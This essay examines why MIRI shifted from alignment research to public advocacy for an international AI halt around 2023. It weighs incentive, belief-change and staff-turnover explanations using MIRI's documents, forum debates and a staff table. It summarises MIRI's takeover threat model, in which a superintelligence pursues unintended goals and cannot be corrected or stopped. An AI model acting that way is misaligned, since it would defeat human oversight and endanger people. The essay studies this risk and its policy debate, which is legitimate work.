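# MIRI's turn to public communication and the growth of AI pause advocacy: did incentives move people from analysis to action?

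## What is being tested, and how did things stand before 2023?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000. It first spent years largely on building a community of supporters. From 2013 to 2020 it worked mainly on alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Meanwhile, PauseAI and similar campaign groups grew from one protest in 2023 to organised chapters in more than 15 countries. They demand a pause in the development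 of more capable general-purpose AI. Most proposals would impose the pause through an international treaty and keep it in place until developers can show that going further is safe.

One explanation for this history is that people who worried about AI kept to research because funders paid for it, colleagues respected it and they enjoyed doing it, while public campaigning offered none of these incentives. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes this argument in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He writes that status goes to research, and that changing minds has no equivalent of the h-index, the usual score for how often other scholars cite a researcher's papers. He adds that funders find research safer, since a useless paper only wastes effort while a clumsy campaign can do damage. He estimates that, as a result, US AI governance has roughly 3.6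 researchers for every advocate. He acknowledges an interest, as his own organisation does the kind of work he wants more of.

That ratio measures where people work, but not why they work there. It could be the same if everyone in the field sincerely believed that research was the more useful activity. It also covers only governance staff, so it leaves out alignment researchers of the kind MIRI employed.

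Analysis here means alignment research, forecasting and papers on strategy or policy, which specialists mostly write for one another. Action means trying to change what governments and companies do through politicians or the public, for example by lobbying, protesting, or publishing open letters and popular books. Technical governance, which is research on how governments could define, verify and enforce limits on AI, falls between the two. The daily work resembles analysis, but the results are of little use unless somebody persuades a government to want limits. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who dissented from the 2024 decision in a footnote to the announcement, wanted more technical work to support regulation, written for regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. A mathematician who starts working on treaty verification has not necessarily become a campaigner.

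### Three explanations

The simplest alternative to the incentive explanation is that people turned to advocacy because their beliefs about the facts changed. If so, their stated estimates should have shifted before they began advocating. They might have come to expect powerful AI sooner, or lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time. Beliefs about politics matter as much as beliefs about AI, since someone could think AI extremely dangerous for fifteen years and start campaigning only after deciding that voters might listen.

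Incentives changed if advocacy began to bring people money, status or jobs, or stopped putting them at risk. If that change explains the shift to advocacy, the grants, salaried posts or respectable colleagues should have appeared before people took up campaigning. People who started campaigning while it still paid badly and their friends found it embarrassing would count against this explanation.

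It is also possible that hardly anyone converted. On the change-of-people explanation, researchers mostly stayed researchers and newcomers did the advocacy, so one should find few individuals who switched and many new hires in the new posts. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI (2024) raised this at once. He welcomed the new strategy but wondered whether staff whom MIRI may have recruited for technical knowledge, and for optimism about solving alignment, could pivot to work that needs quite different skills. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many people in AI safety came through it.)

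All three explanations can operate together, and in an organisation they probably will. For example, leaders might change their minds and hire communicators, who come because the work now pays a salary. The incentive claim also partly involves a change of people. If researchers stayed because they enjoyed hard puzzles, they would still enjoy them after a funder changed its priorities, so new money for advocacy would mostly attract other people.

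Beliefs are also hard to infer from public statements. The CeSIA essay reports that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to its author about extinction are vaguer about it in public. If someone's public estimate of the danger rises after the subject becomes respectable, they may just be stating an estimate they already held privately. Statements from before 2023, when people risked more by being candid, are therefore better evidence than later ones.

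One case cannot establish a general law about what moves people from analysis to action, and MIRI is a small and unusual organisation whose founder has led opinion in its field for two decades. The case can still weaken a strong version of the incentive claim. If people moved before anyone rewarded them for it, rewards were not necessary, at least for those people.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, began with the opposite of its present purpose. According to its 2024 account, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined the question properly and decided he had been completely wrong. The organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

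Its reason for fear has stayed fairly stable since. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task) would very likely pursue goals its makers never intended. Such a system would outmatch humanity scientifically, economically and militarily, so people could not correct or stop it once its goals conflicted with their survival.

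From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly built communities. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and helped create LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director described all twelve years of its existence as largely "movement-building" and said this work had succeeded well enough for the institute to pivot to research. MIRI thus chose to stop its outreach after years of doing it, and made the reverse move a decade later. The earlier outreach had a narrower aim, which was to produce supporters and potential researchers, and it did not seek a law or a treaty.

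MIRI (2013) gave its reasons for stopping. It doubted that more public outreach had high marginal value, and it pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had taken up the same task with prestige that MIRI could not match. Within research, it preferred mathematics to strategy or philosophy, partly because mathematics gets academic "traction" more easily. Any mathematician with the right background can understand a clearly defined problem, and may enjoy it without caring about AI risk. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

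MIRI wanted academic attention in order to get good mathematicians working on its problem, so its open choice of work that earns such attention supports the incentive explanation less than it first appears to. The timing of the funding does not fit that explanation either. In August 2015 GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each, and recorded a $10 million donation by Elon Musk for grants to researchers on AI risk. MIRI had made its choice more than two years earlier, when it called itself somewhat short of funds for hiring.

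MIRI then worked on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoning system should behave. One early problem was how such a system could rewrite itself and still trust the result. In 2017 MIRI added an engineering-heavy programme and made it the main focus. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. It did not turn to campaigning at that point.

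### The case against campaigning

MIRI's reticence was typical of its field. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that historically played an "inside game", working behind the scenes. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, makes the harsher claim that the work excluded the public by design.

The most common reason was that the public would not understand, and MIRI's own experience gave this some support. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes a year of small efforts, including talks on controlling superintelligence to about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford and 20 at Facebook. The only talks that the director knew had led to donations were those at a summit for effective altruists. MIRI also invited several major journalists to each of two events in the San Francisco Bay Area, but neither led to a major press story. He blamed "inferential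 distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the conclusion. Indirect methods did better. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches habits of reasoning, and the story was the most common way that new donors and researchers had first encountered MIRI's ideas. The following year, MIRI (2014) planned to cut public outreach further and leave most of it to the university institutes and a few sympathetic outsiders.

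This was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The audiences were tiny, and the director himself said it was early to look for results. More importantly, MIRI was asking whether listeners would become researchers or donors. The number of people persuaded at a technology company can't show whether ordinary voters would support regulation.

Yet the conclusion spread, or others reached it independently. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US organisation and first encountered the subject through effective altruism, recalled the received wisdom in an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. People used to say that the argument "bounces off" the public, and that if you took it to politicians, they would think you were crazy and you would lose whatever influence you had. That left solving the problem technically and befriending the people building AI. Elmore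 now rejects this strategy but thinks it made sense historically.

Others feared that the public would listen but misunderstand. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, later one of the field's main funders, would prioritize the subject, but he warned that it would be easy to do harm. He believed that attempts to raise the profile of the risks had already contributed to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which could bring premature or counterproductive regulation. The case for restraint depended partly on how bad one thought the situation was. Karnofsky's worry makes sense given that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or a little more and expected its effects to be mostly good, but it makes much less sense for someone who expects extinction.

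In the same essay, Karnofsky complained that the culture and institutions of mainstream AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage with these risks. In 2016, then, alignment research brought little status in the wider profession. Any respect it earned came from a small circle, so the claim that research brought prestige holds only for that circle or for later years.

Ties to the AI companies were another reason not to push for a slowdown. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) collected the arguments she had heard against trying to slow AI progress, beginning with some from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that pushing for slower progress would be a kind of betrayal of people at the companies, who were good friends of the safety community and whose friendship helped keep safety on the companies' agenda. Pressure would also fall hardest on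 the most careful companies and on the United States, so more reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Elmore criticizes the same closeness, comparing it to climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. She says the companies won over the people who might have objected, though she grants that joining the companies to work on safety had seemed the right idea at the time.

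Grace also listed the objection that delay was futile because we would only die a few years later. Others thought that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well, or that convincing even AI professors, let alone the rest of humanity, was practically impossible. She replied that her colleagues put enormous effort into alignment despite its enormous difficulties, but treated difficulties in politics as a reason to stop thinking.

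Grace also listed motives that people are less willing to admit, which come closest to the claim about incentives. Working out how to make minds from mathematics is a deep and absorbing project that feels right to join, while campaigning against someone else's project feels hostile. People who love technology hate to look like Luddites, and some hoped that AI would arrive soon enough to save them from dying of old age. She also thought the whole subject was under something like a taboo. Her list does not include money. The rewards she describes are mostly pleasures and the avoidance of discomfort, which a new grant programme for advocates would not do much to change. Grace cautioned that she was describing a large community from one person's viewpoint and was not sure that any of this fully explained the silence.

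The originator of the main campaign at ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, is far less careful. In his 2026 essay *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, he argues that for a decade fear, ties to AI companies and a taste for over-clever plans led the community to produce alternatives to plain public warning. He thinks its professionalism was often a form of avoidance. One critic replied in the comments that people might work on testing AI systems, or on modest policy steps, because they expect more good to come of it, and that the essayist would need to show his own methods worked better before accusing them of worse motives. The critic has a point, because sincere belief could have produced much of the pattern of choices that the essay documents.

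The fear of losing credibility shows how hard it is to separate beliefs about consequences from incentives. Elmore's colleagues did not want to squander influence that served the cause but was also their own standing. Someone might keep quiet to protect the cause or to protect a career. The behavior would look the same, and I doubt that the people involved could always have said which reason they were acting on.

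The question was at least open to debate in late 2022. A LessWrong post that year urged more people to leave technical research and work on "buying time". In the CeSIA essay's retrospective account, the prevailing view on the forum was that bad outreach backfires, and that people would do it badly. When Grace published her essay on 22 December, she had been arguing about it in person for many months and had the impression that people had moved toward her view. This is one person's impression of her own circle, but much of the shift she describes must have come before the open letters and opinion polls of 2023.

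## Why did MIRI turn from research to public communication?

In December 2020 MIRI gave up on its main research programme with nothing to replace it. Since 2017 its staff had been trying to invent new foundations for AI, so that people could follow a system's reasoning and control its goals. Developers normally make AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network to improve its outputs, and nobody understands in detail what those numbers do. MIRI hoped to find a practical method that did not depend on gradient descent.

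In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that he could not tell whether the project had "largely failed" because his team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He stopped partly because alignment researchers have to finish before someone builds smarter-than-human AI, and he thought his team was moving too slowly. MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of what other alignment researchers proposed, so they did not see a more promising project to join elsewhere.

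MIRI considered three options, all of them technical research: hosting a wider mix of approaches, committing to one new approach, or reusing parts of the old work. Donors had supported MIRI strongly that year, so a shortage of research money does not explain the later turn to public communication. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally still called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

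### The pessimistic essays

While it looked for other plans, MIRI published a good deal about why it expected the worst. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for a "miracle", meaning a welcome surprise that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong. Summarizing these writings later, MIRI said that most alignment researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the hard part of the problem. It added that giving up would be a mistake, but so would adopting optimistic assumptions to feel better.

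On April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was a joke, but he meant the pessimism. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised his argument that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plan that could plausibly work, and that people should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival.

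The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. On this scale every doubling of the odds counts equally, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% counts as much as raising it from 10% to about 18%. Someone who expects to fail can therefore still see small improvements as worth working for. The reply's author was willing to assume Yudkowsky was right about all of this, but found the talk of dying with dignity depressing and demotivating.

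This way of thinking made it easier to choose a plan with a poor chance of success, as long as every other plan had a worse one. But in 2022, MIRI still had much more hope in some technical solution than in politics, despite how little technical progress anyone had made, because getting governments to agree to a halt and then enforce it seemed so obviously difficult.

### The surprises of 2023

The first surprise was how much GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff. They took this as evidence that developers could reach world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That left even less time for alignment research.

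The public's reaction mattered more to the change of strategy. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Business Insider, the letter had 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky thought it did not go far enough. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Governments would enforce it by treaty and would have to be willing to attack a "rogue datacenter" from the air. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and MIRI found the first reactions of many non-specialists reasonable and grounded.

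The old fear of public outreach evidently persisted after *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was published. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, one member described non-specialists who were open to the ideas but found the article overwrought and noticed missing links in the argument. Another member, Wil Perkins, strongly opposed showing it to people outside the community because it might put newcomers off effective altruism. Someone replied that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million. The fear had some basis, since a MIRI employee who had helped edit the draft later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake.

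Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, then made the subject easier to discuss by speaking publicly about the danger. MIRI thought their statements had been pivotal. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

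MIRI's last example was the eighth AI Insight Forum, held on 6 December 2023 as part of a series of meetings between US senators and invited experts. Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended. He recalled that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

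Schumer's prepared remarks were more guarded. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he raised the prospect of superintelligent AI and wondered whether other countries would follow if the United States restrained its own developers. But he wanted to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and to consider what guardrails, "if any", the government should adopt. He also thought that most uses of AI were less inherently dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that the participants disagreed, and that some doubted AI smarter than the average human would exist in the near term. MIRI now had a hearing it had not had before, but this had not yet brought agreement with its views.

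Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told senators that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment was human extinction, and that a solution might take several generations of research. His immediate requests were fairly ordinary. He asked for a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development, tests for dangerous capabilities, clearer liability for damage and a registry of advanced chips. He meant these as steps toward an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would also keep the most advanced hardware in a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

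The order of events only partly fits MIRI's account of its reasons. MIRI announced in October 2023 that it was shifting toward broad public communication and that research was no longer its top priority. The Senate meeting came two months later, so it could only have confirmed that decision. But the podcast and the TIME article came before the new strategy. The reaction to Yudkowsky's public statements surprised his colleagues, and MIRI then made public communication its priority.

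Staff also changed their minds about the harm that talking about AI could do. The prevailing view at MIRI had long been that describing how powerful AI might become would excite people and make them build it faster. By 2023, many staff thought AI had already attracted so much energy and attention that keeping quiet no longer helped.

### Two small chances

In January 2024 Bourgon said MIRI had made the decision because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope that governments would agree to stop. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the argument in one sentence and described the new hope as relative.

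To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that at the end of 2022 MIRI had given technical work a 2% chance of success and an international halt 0.5%, and a year later 1% and 3%. The halt would have become the better bet, though both would still have been unlikely to succeed. The overall outlook would also have improved slightly, which fits Bourgon's remark that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier.

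However, to decide what to do, MIRI also needed to know how much its own work could raise each chance. An international agreement might be humanity's best hope even if a small group of mathematicians could do almost nothing to bring it about. Bourgon's evidence that MIRI could make a difference was thin. He cited the "moderate success" of its communications so far, which amounted to less than a year of interviews, articles and meetings.

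A halt would also improve the chance of solving alignment, since it would give researchers more time. Bourgon still planned to fund alignment research but doubted it would succeed unless policy provided that time. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt alignment until it had enhanced human minds, for example by uploading them to computers, and could leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, a long halt is necessary and more alignment research in the meantime is not much use.

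A poll in autumn 2023 asked most MIRI researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher answered 52. These are short forecasts for a research programme that might need generations. But Bourgon reported no earlier poll for comparison, and he wrote that MIRI had expected AGI to arrive soon even before GPT-4 appeared. The poll therefore supports MIRI's sense of urgency but does not show that anyone's forecast had changed. It also covered researchers, whose views may have differed from those of the leaders who chose the strategy.

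### How MIRI planned to persuade people

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its communications plan in May 2024. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Duleba worried that legislators would bargain over a bill until it was useless. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

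In the meantime, MIRI made the less dramatic request that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development if they later decide they must. This would require international controls on the computing hardware AI needs and a workable procedure for using them. Because an off-switch only keeps an option open, a government could agree to one without accepting MIRI's forecast, but having one would not guarantee that anybody used it in time.

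Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Many of them cannot check technical claims, so she also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people from national security who were used to thinking carefully about risk. She did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think she needed to. The public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI would also keep talking to highly technical audiences, partly because they were its most committed supporters and partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

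Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay within the Overton window (the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme), and to build up credibility rather than risk it by sounding strange. Duleba replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window. She argued that plenty of other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public. She thought that audiences recognised political manoeuvring and had grown numb to it. Her most important reason was that a diluted message could not produce support for anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. She accepted that, in the short term, people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it.

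This plan is in some tension with Bourgon's testimony. He had asked the Senate for licences, tests and chip registries, which are the sort of measures legislators can trade away. The two are compatible if a campaigner states the full danger and then asks for whatever a government might do first. MIRI refused to soften its description of the risk, but it remained willing to ask for less than a shutdown as a first step.

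MIRI distinguished lasting "rock" content, such as websites and books, from "wave" content, such as social media posts and news interviews, which respond to current events. Somebody might hear about the risk on a talk show, look up MIRI's website, and then follow MIRI on social media for regular reminders. Duleba decided to start with the lasting material, which she saw as the foundation and expected to be most valuable over time. The plans included a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. She also asked people who had long known about the risk but kept quiet to start talking to friends and family.

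MIRI left organising protests and grassroots advocacy to others because it did not think they suited its strengths, although some staff attended protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities either. Duleba thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones, it would be too late to respond. MIRI also did not want to invest in making Yudkowsky more famous, because it was already reaching the limits of his time and energy and hoped to find another spokesperson. Its charitable status restricted how much policy work it could do directly, so it worked with organisations that were freer to lobby.

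### Objections to the change

Thiergart dissented in the January 2024 post itself. According to MIRI, she managed research there and had spent several years in machine learning labs and startups. She agreed that communication and policy work could help in the short term, but thought that over a longer period MIRI could contribute most, relative to other groups, through research. She did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years. Regulators, for example, still lacked sound ways to measure whether an AI system met a safety standard. She expected more from persuading AI companies and academics, with experimental evidence if possible.

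This objection is hard to dismiss because it accepts most of MIRI's premises. Even if governments are the best hope, MIRI might help them more with technical work than with op-eds. Bourgon printed the dissent without answering it. By May, however, MIRI listed technical governance research among its priorities, alongside policy and communications, which was closer to what Thiergart wanted.

A commenter on MIRI's January post feared that a mood of general hopelessness would discourage people from trying to solve alignment. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists in the late 1800s similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute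 rest. Progress came when Einstein dropped that idea. The commenter believed that someone might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

One reader who had found MIRI's pessimism demoralising still defended it, arguing that people should do what they think will work and should not pretend a plan is promising to trick others into attempting it. This answers the complaint about morale well, but it doesn't address the commenter's point that MIRI had drawn a strong conclusion from very few attempts. MIRI's better defence was that if its researchers were right that AGI was about nine years away, a solution that took ten years would probably arrive too late. But half of them expected AGI to take nine years or longer, which left some room for the sudden progress the commenter had in mind.

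Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, warned that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, the public would stop believing MIRI. This could happen even if the progress was not real, because most people could not tell the difference. Everyone else calling for a pause might lose credibility too. He thought that MIRI had once been overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment and was probably overconfident again, this time about how difficult it was.

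Dai thought the risk of doom was more than enough to justify something like a pause. He counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom, even if people survived. He put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 50% too, which makes roughly 75% overall. One could therefore campaign for a pause without claiming that alignment was nearly impossible, and he suggested other messages, such as the danger of giving unwise humans godlike power.

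MIRI's defenders replied that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less. They also pointed out that MIRI did not argue only from extreme difficulty. Policymakers can verify fairly easily that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, which is much easier than verifying that a solution is generations away. As for Dai's other messages, one defender feared that warnings about people misusing AI would encourage governments to race, since each would want to control the technology. These replies are reasonable, but the first concedes what worried Dai most, because accepting the blame for a mistake would not protect the other groups that had made the same demand.

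The fiercest argument came in the discussion of MIRI's May strategy. Matthew Barnett, a critic who had spent years engaging with MIRI's views, understood several people there to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause. His own estimate was below 20%. He complained that MIRI's researchers relied on analogies and rarely predicted anything new that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could test their theory in time. He thought it premature to shut down a field on that basis. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had dismissed neural networks, which turned out to be the successful approach.

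Yudkowsky argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His defenders pointed out that you can predict that a strong chess program will beat you without predicting how. They also noted that nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is (1/2)^60, or less than one in a billion billion. Critics answered that climate forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040, which people can check along the way. Barnett added that physicists and chemists have good theory and plenty of evidence about where their systems end up. The chess example assumes that humanity and AI will be opponents in a contest that only one can win, which is part of what MIRI needs to prove.

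Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views are similar to MIRI's but less extreme, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that if MIRI's pessimistic theory and the optimistic ones predict the same things until it is too late, neither can be tested in time. He thought a better question was whether MIRI avoids specific predictions and bets more than other thinkers do. In his view it did better than the average intellectual, but he and Barnett probably had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. This answers the charge that MIRI was being evasive, but it gives a policymaker little help in choosing between 80% and 20%.

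### Belief and reward in the same events

MIRI describes a change of belief in its own documents, and parts of its account are credible because they were embarrassing to admit. The 2020 announcement, for example, did not help MIRI's reputation as a research organisation. The belief that changed most in 2023 was that the public and politicians would react badly to MIRI's warnings. That belief was also much easier to test than a forecast of extinction, and when Yudkowsky tried warning them, many reacted better than MIRI had expected.

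The good response to the Bankless interview was evidence that campaigning might work, but it also made campaigning less embarrassing. Hinton's and Bengio's statements may have made an international agreement more likely, and they certainly made it more respectable to talk about extinction. Starting to campaign in 2023 would therefore have made sense both for someone who cared only about preventing extinction and for someone who had kept quiet mainly for fear of ridicule.

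MIRI's choice of message is some evidence that its leaders were not mainly seeking status in Washington. They had been advised to sound moderate, but they asked for a worldwide shutdown and expected to lose invitations over it. However, bluntness can earn admiration among MIRI's own supporters, and Duleba saw an opening for a group that spoke plainly.

That MIRI's stated reasons don't mention incentives is much weaker evidence. Organisations seldom tell their supporters that they changed course because the new work brought more attention. Short retellings also simplify the history. In April 2025 MIRI introduced the change by citing trends that increasingly pointed to disaster. But its leaders already expected disaster in 2021 and kept looking for research plans. They changed course only after people outside their field began to listen.

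## Did MIRI's researchers become advocates, or did new people do the new work?

After MIRI's leaders changed its strategy in 2023, it mostly hired new people to campaign rather than turning its mathematicians into campaigners. MIRI had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to Roko, a forum user who had looked up one of its tax filings. In spring 2026, its *Team* page listed 26. Five ran the organisation, ten worked in communications (up from two at the start of 2024), about six worked on technical governance, three had other research jobs and two worked in operations.

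The table below traces 18 people through newsletters, staff lists and, where they have written any, their own accounts.

| Person | Before the change | Since 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | Chief executive, public speaker | Switched, but from management |
| Nate Soares | Chief executive, main author of the agent foundations agenda | President, co-author of the book, public speaker | Switched to advocacy |
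| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow, popular writer | Co-author of the book, public speaker | Switched to advocacy |
| Peter Barnett | Alignment researcher at MIRI from December 2022 | Technical governance researcher | Switched to technical governance |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations researcher | Same research, outside MIRI | Left, stayed in research |
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations researcher | Unclear | Left |
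| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Agent foundations researcher | Unclear | Off the staff list by 2026 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Agent foundations researcher | Research post at MIRI | Stayed in research |
| Benya Fallenstein | Agent foundations researcher | Research post at MIRI | Stayed in research |
| Rob Bensinger | Communications | Communications | No change |
| Duncan Sabien | Unclear | Communications from late 2024 | Moved within MIRI, status in 2026 unclear |
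| Lisa Thiergart | Alignment researcher elsewhere | Founded the Technical Governance Team | Joined in 2023, off the staff list by 2026 |
| Gretta Duleba | Relationship counsellor, earlier a Google manager | Communications manager, then worked on the book | Joined in 2023, left in early 2026 for alignment research |
| Harlan Stewart | Teacher, then researcher at AI Impacts | Communications, now head of outreach | New hire |
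| Mitchell Howe | Unclear | Writer, now lead media analyst | New hire |
| Joe Rogero | Unclear | Writer and editor | New hire |
| Aaron Scher | Alignment researcher elsewhere | Technical governance researcher | New hire |
| David Abecassis | Video game designer | Technical governance researcher | New hire |

These records are incomplete and sometimes out of date. MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed Demski and Garrabrant in December 2024, about six months after MIRI had parted with their team, so a name on such a page is weak evidence that the person still worked there. MIRI also described the page's list of researchers as incomplete. All five mathematicians on it worked on theory, and no engineers from the programme that MIRI gave up in 2020 appear on it. Sabien is missing from the spring 2026 list, but he may never have left, because his LessWrong author page carries MIRI's post for the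 book's first anniversary that September.

### The leaders

Soares and Yudkowsky are the clearest examples of MIRI researchers who became advocates. Soares came to MIRI from a software job at Google and wrote most of its agent foundations agenda, which Yudkowsky's work in mathematical logic had shaped. But both had done more than research. Soares had spent years running the organisation, and Yudkowsky had written for general readers since at least 2006, when he began the blog posts that led to LessWrong. Campaigning was therefore a smaller change for him than it would have been for a mathematician who had written only for other mathematicians.

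Bourgon had never been a researcher at MIRI. He joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering, worked his way up through operations, and was already running the institute day to day when he became chief executive.

These three also became MIRI's spokespeople, although MIRI had hoped to find somebody else. In 2023 journalists and broadcasters wanted more interviews than MIRI could give. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe called spokesperson an especially hard role to fill, and the three appearances he highlighted from 2024 were all Yudkowsky's. By mid-2026 the work had shifted to Soares and Bourgon. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a quarterly update, listed two long interviews with Soares and his part in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, along with Bourgon's appearances at Yale and on Fox News. New staff did most of the new work, but the spokespeople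 had been at MIRI for a decade or more.

### What happened to the agent foundations team

In its January 2024 strategy post, MIRI promised that it would "of course" continue its alignment research programmes and that the research team would expand. By June, it had parted ways with the agent foundations team.

According to *MIRI updates* (2024), the newsletter that announced this, senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under fiscal sponsorship. Under sponsorship, MIRI would have provided legal status and administration, and the group would have been funded by donations earmarked for it. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. The leaders chose a complete separation instead. In the comments, someone from MIRI explained that they did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting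 it, though the commenter thought it good on balance that the research existed.

One reader argued that a pause is only worth having if someone uses the extra time, and asked why an organisation campaigning for one would decline even to sponsor research on the problem the pause is for. If the answer was that smarter, enhanced humans would do this work later, the reader added, they would surely want as much earlier work as possible to build on. The commenter from MIRI replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The commenter did not dispute the reader's principle, but the reply shows how low MIRI's leaders now rated the research that had occupied MIRI for years.

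Others thought the split would help both sides. MIRI could be more controversial without tying the mathematicians to its politics, and the mathematicians could raise money from people who disliked those politics. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that its members would be better off managing themselves than "being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work."

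The new home did not really materialise. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but AFFINE received only relatively small amounts. According to a later comment, the researchers were still applying for money separately.

Demski (2024) wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after a little over a month without a job. The decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, first because he took part in the discussions that led to it and then because he had to look for work and apply for grants. He had not found funding, but for the sake of his sanity and happiness he had mostly stopped worrying about that and gone back to "the most important things." He set up a Patreon page where readers could pay him directly, though he did not expect it to become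 his main income.

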